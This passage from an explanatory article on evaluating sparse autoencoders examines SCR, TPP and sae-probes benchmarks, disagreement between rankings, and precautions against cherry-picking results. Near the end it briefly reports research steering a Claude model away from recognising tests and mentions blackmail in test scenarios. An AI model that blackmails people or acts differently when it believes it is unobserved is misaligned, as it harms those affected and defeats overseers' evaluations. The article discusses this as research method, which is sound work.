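At N = 500, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores. This may be because a good SAE represents the misleading cue with only a few latents, so removing 500 also destroys much else that the probe needs. A poor SAE would spread the cue over many latents, so removing them would raise its score. If the result carries over to language models, even a gap of 0.10 on this test would be a reason to suspect that the higher-scoring SAE is worse.

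SCR is also unreliable at N = 10. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions, and it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP scores at N = 10 had essentially no relation to SAE quality. At every setting, TPP tracked quality better on directions the SAEs were not expected to contain, so it seems to measure something other than its name suggests. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

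Sparse probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on the tasks where a good SAE should do well. But its scores hit a ceiling on the simplest tasks, where almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 with 16 latents, although their average cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

In other versions of the artificial data, the correlation between SCR at N = 10 and quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, so testing only one version could have led to almost any verdict on SCR. Also, no network computes with these artificial directions, so the experiment can show whether a benchmark rewards SAEs for finding the directions that make up the activations, but not whether a language model uses the directions that an SAE finds.

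### What sae-probes gets right and what it misses

Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six tests. It has little noise, and it separated the four quite different SAEs well throughout training. He attributes this to its many datasets and the careful fitting of each probe.

But one of his controls shows a serious flaw in sae-probes and the test of automated labels, which use only the latents' activity and never their directions. He shuffled a trained SAE's decoder, so that each latent was active on the same texts as before but had another latent's direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and the score for automated labels at 0.790, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR at N = 10 fell from 0.208 to about zero.

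An engineer who needs a detector can reasonably choose an SAE by its sae-probes score, but that score can't be used to distinguish a good set of steering directions from a scrambled one. Calling it a measure of "SAE quality" obscures the fact that the same score can have construct validity for one purpose and none for another.

Another reason not to chase this score is that the 113 tasks in sae-probes are the ones on which Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs added almost nothing to ordinary classifiers. The tasks are good for ranking SAEs, but a developer who improves an SAE's ranking may only be making it better at a job that logistic regression already does well.

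### Benchmarks that disagree about the winner

Developers usually compare SAEs that differ only slightly, and the benchmarks agree least on these comparisons. For the four quite different SAEs, the average correlation between the rankings from different measures was 0.44. When Chanin trained four variants of a single design, with three random seeds for each, the average fell to 0.08, so a variant's rank on one measure barely predicted its rank on another. Sparse probing with one latent even tended to reverse the ranking from sparse probing with ten, with a correlation of −0.4. Any single correlation is rough with only four SAEs to rank, but the drop in the average suggests that the measures can detect large differences between SAEs and mostly miss small ones.

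Only seven of the 34 measures could distinguish the four variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, including SCR at N = 10, each of the three seeds produced a different winner.

This makes it easy to find a benchmark on which a favoured design comes first. If four variants are equally good, and six benchmarks rank them independently, the chance that a given variant wins at least one is

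1 − (3/4)⁶ ≈ 0.82

Even an honest developer can benefit from this. They might run all six tests and sincerely believe that the one they won is the most relevant.

### How a different choice reverses the verdict on SAEs

Similar choices affect the larger question of whether SAEs are useful at all. Each row below pairs a result that favours SAEs with one that does not:

| What changed | In favour of SAEs | Against SAEs |
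|---|---|---|
| What the baselines could read | Sparse probes that used every token won on 19.6% of datasets | They won on 8.7% once the baselines could use every token too |
| The language of the messages | In the Rakuten project, sparse probes found personal information better than ordinary probes | On English text alone, they did worse |
| How researchers chose latents for steering | Latents chosen by their effect on the output scored 0.546 on one layer | Without that selection, the score was 0.293 |
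| The purpose | An SAE suggested more confirmed hypotheses about headlines than other methods did | SAEs often lose to baselines at detecting and steering known concepts |

Nanda and colleagues point out the result for English. These reversals mean different things. The change in the first row corrected an unfair comparison, so the less favourable result should replace the other. The results in the second row can both be right, and a company should use the one for its customers' language. The difference in steering scores depends on how much work goes into choosing latents, and it partly reflects the removal of concepts that no latent could steer. The last row, which follows Peng, Movva and colleagues' distinction, describes two jobs, and a tool can be good at one and bad at the other.

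We can't say whether SAEs are useful until we specify the job, the alternative they are compared with and how the latents are chosen. Researchers tend to make these choices by convenience. Detection is the easiest job to score, but ordinary probes already do it well without SAEs. Discovery is much harder to score, since no one knows beforehand what there is to find. Averaging over the available benchmarks therefore gives detection too much weight and underrates SAEs. In 2024, researchers overrated SAEs instead, because they relied on reconstruction and sparsity, which were even easier to measure and made each new design look like progress.

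### Safeguards and the failures they answer

Researchers can guard against each of these failures, but no single precaution covers them all:

| Failure | Safeguard | The hospital's version |
|---|---|---|
| People choose the task or setting after seeing where their method wins | Fix the tasks, settings and winning margin in advance | Decide before testing how far the latent must beat the keyword list on next month's messages |
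| A method fits the quirks of the tasks used to develop it | Hold back some tasks until the end | Test on messages from a small group of patients that no one used when choosing the latent |
| Almost any method would have succeeded | Compare with strong baselines | Train a text classifier on the same nurses' labels |
| The gap is noise | Repeat the test and the training | Choose the latent again from SAEs trained with other random seeds |
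| The score measures something else | Include cases with known answers | Rewrite clinical messages in a chatty style and parking complaints in a formal one |

Fixing the task in advance would stop a developer from picking the one benchmark in six that they won. It would not help someone who had committed to SCR at N = 500, because that test tends to rank the worse SAE higher whenever it is chosen. Held-out tasks can fail in a similar way, since detector A will pass again if the lies held back for the final test also come with written admissions. The held-out tasks need to differ from the other tasks in the same way that the goal is likely to.

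Fixing tasks in advance also conflicts with Nanda and colleagues' advice for exploratory projects, which allows researchers to choose a proxy task after they have found something. They acknowledge that there are many ways to find a vector that interferes with a model's habit of saying "I don't know", so success at this would normally mean little. They found the result for the latents on familiar names more convincing because the search that produced those latents did not depend on whether the model refused to answer. A task chosen late can still be a fair test if no one used its outcome to select the feature.

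Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, made a similar point to Nanda and colleagues. Researchers may adjust the steering until the model stops recognising tests, but they should not adjust it to produce more misbehaviour. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. If the team had kept searching for a vector that caused blackmail, it could probably have found one, but the result would have been very weak evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks a situation is real.

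When the goal concerns future models, Nanda and colleagues suggest simulating the expected difficulty where possible. For example, people may be unable to judge the outputs of a model much more capable than they are, so researchers can practise by hiding a current model's outputs from themselves and showing them only to a weaker model. If even the best proxy is very poor, they usually advise waiting until models are capable enough to provide a better one.
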